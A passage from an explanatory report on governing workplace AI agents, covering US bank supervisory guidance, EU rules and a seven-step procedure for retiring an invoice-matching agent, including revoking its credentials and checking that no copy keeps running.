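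The OCC's November framework partly fills this gap. It calls AI "Super Intelligence," following an executive order. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists what a bank may record before deployment and after a material change: what the agent is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it may use, and when a person must review or suspend it. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Neither the framework nor the April guidance sets enforceable standards, although the agencies can act against a bank for unsafe practices.

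Bank examiners are asking about agents. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, citing unnamed sources, that US regulators have asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations.

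European Union rules on financial firms' IT risk recommend that firms record and monitor the dates when outside support for their systems ends, starting with critical systems. A model's retirement date fits that description well, so a bank's register should include it.

Most employee-built agents fall outside both the high-risk rules and bank supervision. The invoice agent is outside both because a manufacturer uses it and it makes no decisions about people's jobs, education or credit. Agents that summarise meetings, answer questions about holiday rules or prepare sales briefs at ordinary companies are also outside both. If the accountant worked at a national bank, the invoice agent would be outside the April guidance but could come up in an examination under the November framework.

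Other laws, including data protection and contract law, still apply to all of them. The EU's AI Act also requires organisations that use any AI system, high-risk or not, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. But for most agents, no supervisor will check whether anyone has run the tests, so the firm has to enforce its own tiers.

### Retiring an agent

A firm should consider retiring an agent in any of these situations:

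- Nobody has used it for three months, and it isn't meant for a rare job such as the year-end accounts.
- Its owner has left and nobody accepts responsibility for it.
- Its upkeep and reviews take more time than it saves.
- It fails its tests on a new model, and nobody can repair it before the old one retires.
- A standard product now does the same job. One adviser told Kotnala that vendors sometimes arrive with a finished product before the client has realised that AI could solve the problem.

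Suppose the firm buys a purchasing system that matches invoices by itself. The accountant could retire her agent in seven steps.

1. **Give notice.** She tells the reviewer and everyone who uses the agent's output, including the colleague whose own agent forecasts cash from the payment drafts. A month is reasonable. A one-day trial shutdown during that month will reveal users she didn't know about.
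2. **Export the instructions and records.** She saves the instructions, reference files, settings, test set and register entry, along with the logs. The firm should keep the logs for as long as suppliers can dispute a payment, and a high-risk agent's logs for at least the six months in Article 26.
3. **Hand over the work.** Processing all 400 invoices by hand would take 40 hours a week, so if the new system isn't ready, the firm needs a full-time person. It is safer to move one group of suppliers at a time.
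4. **Turn off the trigger and reconcile.** Invoices will keep arriving in the same mailbox, and somebody has to read it. The accountant compares the invoices received in the last two weeks with the payments drafted, so that the firm neither misses an invoice nor pays one twice.
5. **Remove credentials and connectors.** IT cancels any keys in the systems that issued them, because deleting the agent may leave them working. It also disconnects the stored logins and closes any account that only the agent used.
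6. **Remove people's access.** Colleagues may still be able to open the agent's files, logs or test copy. At GSA, some employees kept access to a retired robot for almost ten months.
7. **Delete the agent and its copies.** The accountant keeps the register entry and marks it as retired, with the date and the name of whoever now does the work.

To check that nothing is still running, she then sends a harmless test invoice to the mailbox and confirms that the old agent drafts no payment. For the next month, IT looks for successful and failed sign-ins by the agent's account in the mailbox, purchasing and payment systems. Failed sign-ins show that a forgotten copy or another program is still trying to connect.

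If the agent had its own Anthropic API key, IT can also check the export of usage by key to confirm that the key has not been used since the shutdown. IT should repeat these checks after the year-end accounts are finished, since a copy of the agent that runs only once a year would not have appeared in the first month.
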